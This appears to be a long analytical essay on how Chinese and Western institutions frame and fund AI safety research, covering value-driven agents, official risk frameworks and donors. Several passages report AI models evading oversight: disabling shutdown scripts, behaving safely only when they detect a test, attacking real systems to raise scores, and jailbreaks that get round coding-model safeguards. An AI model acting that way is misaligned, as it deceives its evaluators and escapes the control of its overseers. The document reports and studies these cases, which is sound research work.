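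Chinese law shows the same pattern within one country. A judge will ask whether a chatbot's provider was careless but whether a car was defective, even if the two products come from the same city and their makers share a belief about AGI. National choices matter at an earlier stage, because the Chinese state pays for robots on a large scale, and more robots will eventually mean more people within reach of one. If Chinese researchers come to publish an unusual amount on physical harm, this may be the main reason, even for engineers who have never thought about AGI.

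## How brain-inspired research turns alignment into a question of built-in values

Standards and liability rules constrain a robot from outside, but nobody can write a rule for everything that happens in a home. Zhu Songchun and his colleagues at BIGAI, his institute in Beijing, propose testing a robot by having it cross a room where someone has left a cup at the edge of a table. The robot has no instruction to move the cup, and no standard covers the case, so it will move the cup only if its design makes it prefer a safe room to a dangerous one. The researchers think an AI needs values of its own before anyone can call it general, let alone trust it.

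Companies that build language models usually train the network first and then correct it with people's ratings of its answers. Hannas and colleagues doubt that this correction carries over reliably to new prompts, because a language model has no explicit "moral engine". They cite a study in which the same model responded differently to the same ethical dilemma in different languages. A designer who starts with values instead has to decide which drives the machine begins with and predict which goals they will lead it to learn.

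Zeng Yi's laboratory takes its ideas from the brain and from the evolution of mammals. Zhu borrows more from child psychology, so the label "brain-inspired" fits him only loosely. But both want to model AI on the human mind, including its capacity to care about things.

### Zhu's value-driven agents

Zhu describes the approach behind language models as "large data for small tasks", since predicting the next piece of text is simple. He wants the reverse, an agent that learns from little data and handles tasks nobody planned for. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he says he has advocated this since 2010, after helping to pioneer the data-driven approach at American universities.

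His design combines a cognitive architecture with sets of skills and values. BIGAI demonstrates it with TongTong, an agent that appears as a little girl in a simulated world and plans according to its own goals. Zhu reports that it matches a three- or four-year-old child on his institute's own test. He also presents the morality that emerges from this design as a solution to AGI safety, which is an ambitious claim for a design demonstrated only at a young child's level.

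The test's name, the Tong Test, comes from the Chinese character for "general" and has no connection with the Tong who led the vat experiment. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Here φ_initial is the set of situations in which the task can begin, and φ_target is the set of situations that count as success. Filling a cup begins in any scene with an empty cup and ends in any scene where that cup is full. A program can generate endless tasks by recombining objects, rooms and people. Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed number of tasks could prove generality, because if N tasks aren't enough, adding one more won't be enough either. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap, but their practical point is sound, since situations that nobody listed keep arising in homes.

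An agent that faces endless possible tasks has to choose among them, and values are supposed to guide the choice. In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on, so it depends on the task. Peng and colleagues instead use the word to mean a preference that the agent keeps across tasks, such as for tidiness over mess. In their example of how values lead to action, hunger gives a monkey the task of getting a banana, and the monkey climbs the tree because gravity rules out a two-metre jump.

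The test gives an agent six scores, five for abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. Clearing a table, for example, might call for vision at level 2, movement and reasoning at level 3, and values at level 2. Hannas and colleagues list five levels of value, from survival needs up to the good of the group. The lowest two are kinds of "self-value", and the two above them concern the agent's dealings with others. To score values, the examiner puts the agent in a scene without giving it a goal and watches what it does.

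The vat experiment showed that behaviour alone can't reveal why an agent acted. An agent might move the cup only because its training rooms never had cups near an edge. Peng and colleagues would make this less likely by generating new scenes for every test, but they concede that testers can run only a finite number of tests. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls such tests useful tools but warns against treating them as definitive measurements.

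If the "self-value" at the lowest levels of Zhu's design includes the agent's own survival, the design deliberately gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Other safety researchers fear that such a reason will arise by accident. Peng and colleagues also call for systems independent of the agent's values to constrain what it does, so even in this scheme, built-in values don't replace outside control.

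Despite Zhu's low opinion of language models, BIGAI now puts them in robots. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of household activities in which these robots must respect people's preferences as well as physical limits. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a simulator for testing language models on eight types of task, including setting a table and packing luggage. The models receive careful prompts but no retraining. Most of the tasks measure ability, but choosing a gift also requires guessing what someone else values.

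### An experiment with robot scouts

Peng and colleagues cite an experiment from *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) as an example of how a machine could learn people's values by interacting with them. Students played a browser game in which they commanded three simulated robots, called scouts, that had to cross a largely hidden map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect gold. Each student received one of seven sets of priorities, such as one that put most of the weight on time. The scouts didn't know these priorities and began by giving each goal a weight of 25%.

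In each round, every scout could propose a route, which the student accepted or rejected. The program assumed that students tend to accept routes that serve their priorities:

P(accept) = e^(β θ·f₁) / (e^(β θ·f₁) + e^(β θ·f₀))

Here θ is the scouts' current estimate of the four weights, f₁ and f₀ measure how well the team's possible plans achieve each goal with and without the proposed route, and β measures how reliably the student picks the better option. After each answer, the program adjusted θ to make that answer more probable.

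The program also treated the student's answers as an attempt to teach the scouts. Someone who says they like warm coffee probably doesn't mean hot coffee, because they could have said "hot". In the same way, the program compared the student's three answers with the seven other combinations the student could have given, and moved θ further towards priorities that would explain the choice. Psychologists call this ability to reason about what others believe and want *theory of mind*.

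The final analysis covered 135 students from two Californian universities, in three groups of 45 that differed only in how much the scouts explained. Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the student's. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| What students saw | Scouts' estimate of the student's priorities (τ) | Students' estimate of the scouts' priorities | Average playing time |
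|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
| Main benefit of each route | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Benefits and costs | 0.5 | Improved, and the most accurate | 32.3 minutes |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means the scouts ordered about three in four pairs of goals correctly, compared with three in five at 0.2. The learning program was the same for every group, so the explanations must have helped students give more informative answers. Full explanations gave the scouts no clear advantage over brief ones, but they helped students understand the scouts. The groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end. Yuan and colleagues left out 13 students whose alignment scores were outliers, and excluding people based on the outcome being studied can make scores within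 each group look more consistent than they were.

This is good evidence that a program can learn priorities from a few rounds of feedback, but weaker evidence about values. The experimenters invented the priorities, and the scouts started with a list of the four goals a person might have. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) describes value alignment as a person and a robot each understanding why the other acts. But it is possible to understand someone's motives without serving their interests, as a con artist does. The scouts served the student's priorities only because their program made them adopt whatever priorities they inferred.

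Later experiments relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the person and the robot each have their own priorities, and neither set is treated as correct. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat (2024) asked whether matching the two sets always helps. In simulations, matching mattered for trust when the task was very risky. In an experiment with people, a robot that adapted during the task gained trust if it had started without a good idea of the person's values. The scout game may have been too safe for trust to vary.

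DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided most of the money for the scout experiment, and the work took place mainly in California, so it would be misleading to call the experiment Chinese. Zhu and two colleagues did, however, do some of the analysis and writing while they worked for Beijing institutions. The article opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes we put into machines, which also influenced the research on loss of control.

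### Zeng's plan to start with empathy

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, deny that human feedback can make an AI moral. Adapting a teaching of the sixteenth-century philosopher Wang Yangming, they argue that an AI contains neither good nor evil before training, and that training on human data puts in both. Feedback is supposed to teach the AI to tell good from evil, but that takes understanding, which they think current AI lacks because it has no sense of self.

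The argument doesn't depend on Wang Yangming, though the reference to him looks like a specifically Chinese influence on a safety problem. The same passage also relies on Descartes, and the main argument comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals care for their young. She argues that this care gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups, motivated by fear of exclusion and pleasure in approval.

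Zeng and colleagues want to repeat this development in a machine. It would first learn to perceive its own body, remember its experiences and recognize the effects of its actions. It could then use that experience to work out what others think and feel, and to care about their interests. They compare this to raising a child, and want to start while people can still control the machine.

They supplement empathy with automated checks for misaligned values, because an AI that understands minds well can also deceive people. People make the final decision. More unusually, they propose "co-alignment", in which human values change too. They see no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People and machines would then work out shared values.

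Co-alignment is hard to reconcile with the "inviolable red lines" that the same proposal sets for the AI. Either the red lines are exempt from negotiation, and people still impose the most important values on the AI, or they are negotiable, and the AI can help change them.

*Super Co-alignment* reports no experiments of its own. It cites two studies of empathetic agents as evidence, including the vat experiment, and describes their results as initial. The vat agent acted only on a small grid, with an empathy term written by its designers. Zeng's spiking networks are a related but separate line of work, and the argument for empathy would work equally well in a network of ordinary units. Hannas and colleagues list two papers from 2023, one on evolving spiking networks and one on using them to give cooperating and competing agents a theory of mind.

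### Similar ideas in Japan and the United States

In Japan, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015, promotes AGI made of software modules that correspond to regions of the brain. Supporters hope that people will find such a machine easier to understand than one with a design unlike the brain's. But the plan mainly covers how the machine is organized, and it could still have goals very different from human ones.

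The American researcher Steven Byrnes concentrates on the goals. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which he estimates is about 96% of the brain, starts with no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has drives that come from the genome. It rewards the learning subsystem, for example when a hungry person eats. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that evolution also made play and exploration rewarding, which have no immediate use but teach skills for later.

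Byrnes would identify the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them and install them in an AGI. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he distinguished this "social-instinct AGI" from "controlled AGI", whose designers choose its goals more directly. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he calls the safe use of brain-like algorithms "an open technical problem". The editing alone would be delicate, because a careless copy of human social instincts could include pleasure at a rival's sadness. Seeing someone sad can make a person sad or, if the two are rivals, pleased, and it is unclear what in the brain determines which reaction occurs.

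In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, who work mostly at American institutions, review Byrnes's proposal along with many others. They admit that a species that wages war is an odd model for safe AI, so they suggest copying only some human features. One they like is that many human drives fade once satisfied. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An agent whose reward shrank with each paperclip would probably stop long before that.

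Nobody can yet infer the brain's rewards from brain data. Mineault and colleagues show that scores for how closely artificial networks match the visual brain barely changed for six years. In one comparison they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. A close match therefore doesn't reveal the brain's own objective.

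Even known values are hard to combine. Mineault and colleagues imagine a programmer who turns Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into one formula:

L = β₁Law₁ + β₂Law₂ + β₃Law₃

In practice, one term tends to dominate the others, and it is hard to find weights that prevent this in every situation. The vat agent's reward also adds up separate terms.

Mineault and colleagues also discuss "AI domestication", in which agents go through stages modelled on evolution, from simple movement to cooperation. They compare the result to dogs, which can live with people because the two species share much of their brain circuitry for social behaviour. Intermediate stages would also greatly shorten the search for a good design. A design that depends on 20 yes-or-no choices is one of about a million, but someone who knows four evenly spaced points along the way has to check at most 5 × 16 = 80 combinations.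 However, nobody has identified these points for kindness.

Zeng's group and the American reviewers both look for the roots of human values in other mammals. A shared interest in neuroscience explains this better than nationality does. The national difference is clearer in the researchers' standing. Zhu and Zeng direct institutions in Beijing, while Byrnes set out his programme in a series of blog posts.

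### Choosing, checking and keeping values

Peng and colleagues want an AGI to follow the values of human society, "rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". But people disagree about values, even about the preference for tidiness, so specific individuals will have to decide which ones to build in. A defender could fairly reply that human feedback also builds in the values of the people who rate the answers, and that critics can at least read an explicit list. However, Peng and colleagues also allow values to be implicit, acquired by the agent through learning, in which case critics would have no list to read.

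Someone would also have to check that the machine has the intended values. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) tests this on small grids by asking a robot which of two routes it prefers, or what it would do in selected squares. A few good questions can reveal a lot when the values concern only the colours of squares. There is far more to ask about in a household, and the answers may not be honest. Anthropic's models attacked real systems while writing that their surroundings were simulated. The Tong Test takes place in a simulation, so an agent that recognized the simulation could move the cup during the test and then ignore a cup in a real kitchen.

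Co-alignment makes alignment even harder to check, because the person's values are also supposed to change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) concludes that researchers do not yet know how to assess alignment while people and agents keep influencing each other.

Values may also change as the machine learns. The drive to eat helped people when food was scarce, but Mineault and colleagues note that some people blame it for obesity now that rich food is plentiful. This resembles goal misgeneralization, with an innate drive in place of a training score. People also learn to want things that no gene specifies, such as money. A designer who builds in a few good drives therefore doesn't know what goals the machine will eventually develop.

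Copying a whole brain might preserve more of the original's restraint, but the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that an emulated brain may behave less morally than the original because its surroundings and abilities would differ. A machine only inspired by the brain may be less safe than an emulation, since it could lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep. Supporters of brain-inspired machines reply that we at least know a great deal about human drives and can anticipate where they go wrong.

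### Built-in values and the Communist Party

Hannas and colleagues think the approach also suits China's rulers. Officials find large language models hard to censor because nobody can see exactly how the models produce their answers. A machine driven by socialist values from the start would keep to official limits without being censored, and would reinforce state ideology "potentially forever".

Some of Zhu's statements support this reading. He says that trust between people depends on shared values, and that whether a model is safe to use in areas important to the national economy depends on whether it understands human values. But any safety researcher could say much the same. Hannas and colleagues describe the political motive only as likely, and they infer it largely from how well the idea would serve the Party.

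The timing and funding of the research suggest that the idea did not originate in censorship. Zhu's claim to have advocated value-driven AI since 2010 is his own later account. But the scout experiment appeared in July 2022, months before ChatGPT made chatbots an urgent problem for censors, and it had American military funding. The Party's interests could still help explain why the work finds support in China now, even if they did not motivate the original research.

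Built-in values would also be poorly suited to censorship. Chinese companies can already train language models to avoid forbidden subjects, and a machine with deeply fixed values might be slow to adapt when the Party changes its line. Zeng's version would suit censors even less, because they could hardly rely on a superintelligence to repeat the Party's values if it also helps to rewrite society's values and asks for its own privacy.

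## How official definitions of safety sort the risks

Before a company can launch a chatbot in China, it has to show the regulator that the model meets official standards. This gives the Communist Party a more direct way to influence chatbots than building socialist values into a machine. Such standards can also influence research. Officials define safety, rank the risks that fall under the definition and write the most urgent ones into a standard. Companies then need a test to show that they comply, and whoever designs or runs the test may publish a paper about it. Researchers who study a risk that officials left out have to find data and money elsewhere.

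### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. The usual Chinese phrase for AI safety can therefore cover the risk that a model deceives its operators, that a hacker steals the model, or that a user gets it to criticize the Chinese Communist Party.

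For years, officials mostly had the political meaning in mind. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that their stock phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" referred to national security and Chinese control of the technology, not to technical safety. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert interviewed by China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, thought this was the first time officials at such a high level had mentioned AI safety in connection with public safety rather than online content.

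China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, uses the word "safety" broadly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework divides risks into three groups: "inherent" risks of the technology, risks from its use, and secondary effects on society. The inherent group includes chatbots that make things up, models that deceive the people evaluating them, and foreign export controls that could cut off the supply of chips. Someone running a Chinese data centre might call a chip embargo a safety problem, though an American alignment researcher would be unlikely to.

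The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, probably confuses outsiders more than specialists. Chinese has separate terms for alignment and loss of control, and TC260 uses both. But a foreigner who searches Chinese papers or budgets for *anquan* will find work on censorship, firewalls and misaligned models mixed together.

### Three official lists in two weeks

Officials can use the same word and still list different risks. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, named five risks at a press conference, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, the regulator highlighted loss of control and biological dangers.

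Twelve days later Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay in a magazine linked to the same regulator. It lists six risks, which concern political security, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopolies, social governance and warfare. It begins with hostile forces that use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours. In the section on cyberattacks, Chen cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI can now find software flaws on an industrial scale.

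Chen does not include loss of control among his six headings. He does mention the algorithmic "black box", but under social governance, because it may amplify prejudice, and he adds that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. Alignment researchers worry about the same opacity because a model could be hiding a wrong goal. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he unsurprisingly thinks of spies and rumours first, and his list is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists fear.

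TC260's framework, released the next day, treats loss of control as a major concern. One of its five principles is to prevent such loss and keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 also describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The last case closely resembles the intrusions by Claude models described earlier.

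Loss of control appears in all three of TC260's groups. A model that deceives its evaluators is an inherent risk, an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own is a risk from use, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a secondary effect. A separate heading for robots covers injuries, emotional dependence and failures that spread through a swarm. A Chinese researcher could cite the framework to support almost any project described so far.

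That flexibility limits how much the framework can steer research, as does its lack of legal force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the previous version was not binding but might preview coming standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority". Chen similarly calls innovation the driving force and security the baseline, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

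### How CAICT ranks the risks

Ranking a list of risks makes it more useful to funders and regulators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks in a November 2025 report. According to AI Safety in China, its method considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology behind it is.

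| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already in use | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots in certain industries leak data |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited | Not stated | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

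CAICT takes maturity into account, which lowers the rank of any danger from a machine that nobody has built yet. If it only multiplied severity by likelihood, AGI might rank first. If a loss of control would do 10,000 times as much damage as a data leak, for example, even a 1% chance of it would count for a hundred times as much as a certain leak. CAICT doesn't give numbers, so we can't tell how it weighs severity, likelihood and maturity.

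This makes sense for a regulator, who can't inspect a system that doesn't exist, but it is a worse guide for research, which has to start before the answer is needed. CAICT seems to recognize the problem, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for AGI risks.

The ranking also depends on when people expect AGI. A researcher who expects it in two years could accept CAICT's method and still put loss of control near the top. So beliefs about AGI can influence research through an official estimate of likelihood, even if nobody at the think tank has an opinion about embodiment or spiking networks. Under CAICT's method, some loss-of-control behaviour should also have moved up the ranking since 2025, because TC260 now treats deceptive models and unauthorized intrusions as having already happened.

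The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. A missing category therefore doesn't prove that an institution's leaders are unaware of a risk.

### What the 2025 standards require

In April 2025 China issued its first three national standards on the security of generative AI. The main one lists 31 risks in five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks in particular fields. An early technical document had also mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China reports that the drafters removed these before publishing the draft standard and did not restore them.

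The standards are officially only recommendations, but companies have to submit keyword lists and test data when they register a model. They also have to fine-tune the model on at least 200 examples of each risk, or 6,200 for all 31. No similar rule requires companies to collect examples of deception. The final version cut the required share of security-related data in annotation from 30% to 3%, which reduced the work for companies.

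Companies also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write and that were sold as a supplement to it. Some test whether a model classifies human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, or academic research as a possible form of extremism. China Media Project concludes that official AI safety puts the regime's political security first, even though some of the 31 risks match international standards.

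### Coding models from category to result

For its 2025 report, CAICT also tested 15 openly available models that write software: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It considered a category of risk that the national standards had dropped, that someone without expertise could use such a model to produce malware.

CAICT gave the models three kinds of task. The first was to write a program from a description. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When the testers used more sophisticated prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The second task was to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, which the models resisted in 53.7% of cases. The third was to explain what a piece of code does. CAICT thought this was less open to misuse, though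 the models made mistakes.

CAICT then rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. But most of the published results are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Outsiders therefore can't easily rerun the tests on the worst models or find out what their developers did differently.

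In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests and promised to issue certificates and publicize the results. A certificate gives a company a reason to work on whatever the test measures. This round includes phones, AI agents and, as before, coding models, so CAICT can direct engineers' attention to them without waiting for a national standard.

There is less evidence that official tests shape research papers. At about the same time, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *PACEbench*, which measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a realistic network. CAICT had tested whether models would agree to write harmful code, whereas *PACEbench* tests whether they can get past several machines and real defences. None of the seven models it tested could get through a firewall, but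 that result looks dated because Chen described industrial-scale attacks less than a year later.

The researchers say they did the work because earlier tests were too easy or too artificial. Merton thought narrower scientific problems of this kind accounted for most short-term shifts of attention. CAICT and the researchers may both be responding to the same improvement in models, so *PACEbench* isn't clear evidence that an official category led to a paper.

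Another CAICT test, run with the payments company Ant Group, shows the influence of a definition more clearly. The testers read the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found sensitive content in 6% of cases, which they called a new kind of "content security risk". Anthropic's monitors read the same sort of text for signs that a model is breaking rules, which the CAICT testers could also have looked for.

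### European, British and American vocabularies

The European Union prefers the term "trustworthy AI". In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is supposed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the expert group's definition, measuring whether a hiring program discriminates against women is central work, while many American safety researchers would consider such work a separate field.

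Definitions of safety framed around rights can still include other risks. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. The term "trustworthy" has also spread to China, where TC260 added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI to its framework.

Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. That month, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at a Paris summit that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, Seed Daily reported.

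Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change, and for alignment that seems to have been largely true. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, although few people would expect that subject from its new name. Evidently the same researchers can work on the same problem under "safety" or "security" in English, as they can in Chinese.

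The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities. It also wanted the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

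The word "demonstrable" has much the same effect as CAICT's criterion of technological maturity, because both favour risks that people can already test for. Officials in rival countries can therefore neglect the same speculative problems even if they share neither a political ideology nor a view of AGI.

Their tests of political content, by contrast, favour opposite answers. In September 2025 the American centre tested DeepSeek's models and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. When China Media Project asked a DeepSeek model to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, the model gave a stock answer about the government's good work. Training a model to give such answers may make it pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

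The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, including in the name of the dialogue it agreed to hold with China in September 2026. This is even more confusing, because researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability.

### Control, safety and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) writes that people in the United States argue about safety and speed, or how fast developers should advance when nobody can fully evaluate their models, while officials in China argue about control and speed. Chinese officials want businesses and citizens to adopt AI quickly, but without weakening the Party's command of information and society. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank.

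Chen's essay is Lee's main evidence. Chen starts with political security and proposes stronger Party leadership and better control of data rather than slower development. The government's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. Lee adds that Chinese developers worry less about a future catastrophe than about breaking content rules, which could ruin their business now.

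Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 doesn't fit this contrast well. Xi called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that fears superintelligent AI, and its memo collects encouraging statements, so it isn't a balanced sample. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, but says he may not have meant alignment as safety researchers understand it.

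Some Chinese scholars are having the debate that Lee calls American. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the government to have the power to suspend development of AI that could threaten human survival. Zeng Yi, who wants AI to develop empathy, co-led a report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organizes. The report proposes halting deployment of models when evaluators find catastrophic risks. The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI, which supports Lee's view that such experts have much less authority than the security and industry ministries.

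Lee also concedes that the ministries don't divide neatly into two camps. The regulator that polices online content supervises TC260, so the same officials oversee the censorship rules and the framework on loss of control. "Control" may mean the Party's control over people, human control over machines, or both.

The American side of the contrast isn't purely about safety either. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would give up America's lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts dismiss both American positions as attempts to contain China. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Johnson's argument was in fact about China. Lee's contrast describes officials'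 public statements reasonably well but is less useful for predicting what a laboratory in either country will study.

### Whether definitions direct research

Chinese researchers published several papers on deception within weeks of the final national standards, even though the drafters had dropped the topic from them. This is rough evidence that official categories do not strongly direct Chinese research.

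A team including Yang Yaodong of Peking University trained a model to check its own reasoning for deception, rewarded it for honest reasoning, and reported 43.8% less deceptive behaviour. At Fudan University in Shanghai, another group studied "evaluation faking", in which a model behaves more safely because it recognizes a test. More capable models did this more often. Both groups had presumably begun their work before April 2025, so the papers don't rule out a delayed effect, but the list of such dangers had been removed from the early document about a year earlier.

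In this case, research may even have influenced the official definition. The Fudan paper appeared in May 2025, and 16 months later TC260's framework included models that hide their abilities during tests. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the Fudan group, so the paper was at most one influence among several.

CAICT's researchers also borrow from abroad. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a report whose four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, one of which runs the police. They cited a German study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and listed failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks. Chinese researchers can therefore encounter an official category in the research literature before a standard introduces it to them.

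An institution can change what it publishes without changing what it studies. In 2024 CAICT's safety benchmark included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". One update a year later covered only hallucination, and Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk. He withdrew that conclusion after finding CAICT's tests of coding models, but those tests don't show whether CAICT still measures the desire for power.

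Official definitions of safety seem to have the most effect where people need official permission. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must have its 2,000 questions ready, so its engineers will spend time on them whatever they consider dangerous themselves. Much of that work never becomes a paper. A professor at Fudan who wants to know whether a model is faking its test results can download one and start without asking for permission, if someone pays for the computing time.

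## How funding and careers fix the research agenda

A professor at Fudan earns the same salary whether they study faked test results or image compression. An independent researcher in Berkeley may also study faked test results, but may have to convince a donor that they are dangerous to get funding, so the donor's view of AI matters.

### Donors and their picture of the danger

Ahmed and colleagues call the people around such donors an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's epistemic culture through four things that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary American student who joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the dangers of AI. The student takes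 a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums after work.

All four sites can affect what that student studies. Career advisers recommend some jobs over others, forecasters predict how soon a danger will arrive, and prizes pay for answers to questions that someone else chose.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's convictions largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Philanthropy then spread these convictions. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong.

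The study was meant to describe one community in depth, and it leaves out others, such as AI ethics researchers who study discrimination and other present harms. It can show how a donor's convictions might reach a research paper, but without a comparison it can't show how often this happens or whether other fields work differently.

The field is small enough for a few donors to matter. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical work, and received $110–130 million in philanthropic funding in 2024. Much of the money seems to come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". That is roughly $100 million a year,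 though the category may be broader than safety research. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field's closed circle of donors more credible.

The same foundation created CSET, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, and committed $55 million to it in 2019. So the fullest argument that China and the West approach AGI differently comes from a think tank founded by a major AI safety donor, and even research on national differences depends on someone thinking it is worth paying for. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the donor had no obvious interest in CSET's advice to support alternatives to language models.

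A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs a threat model, an account of how the catastrophe would happen. Researchers in "AI control", for example, assume that a model may be working against its operators and look for safeguards that would work anyway. Open Philanthropy gave $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the non-profit most closely associated with this approach. The grants make sense for a donor who expects very capable software with goals of its own. A donor who expected most of the harm to come from household robots would presumably have funded physical safety tests instead.

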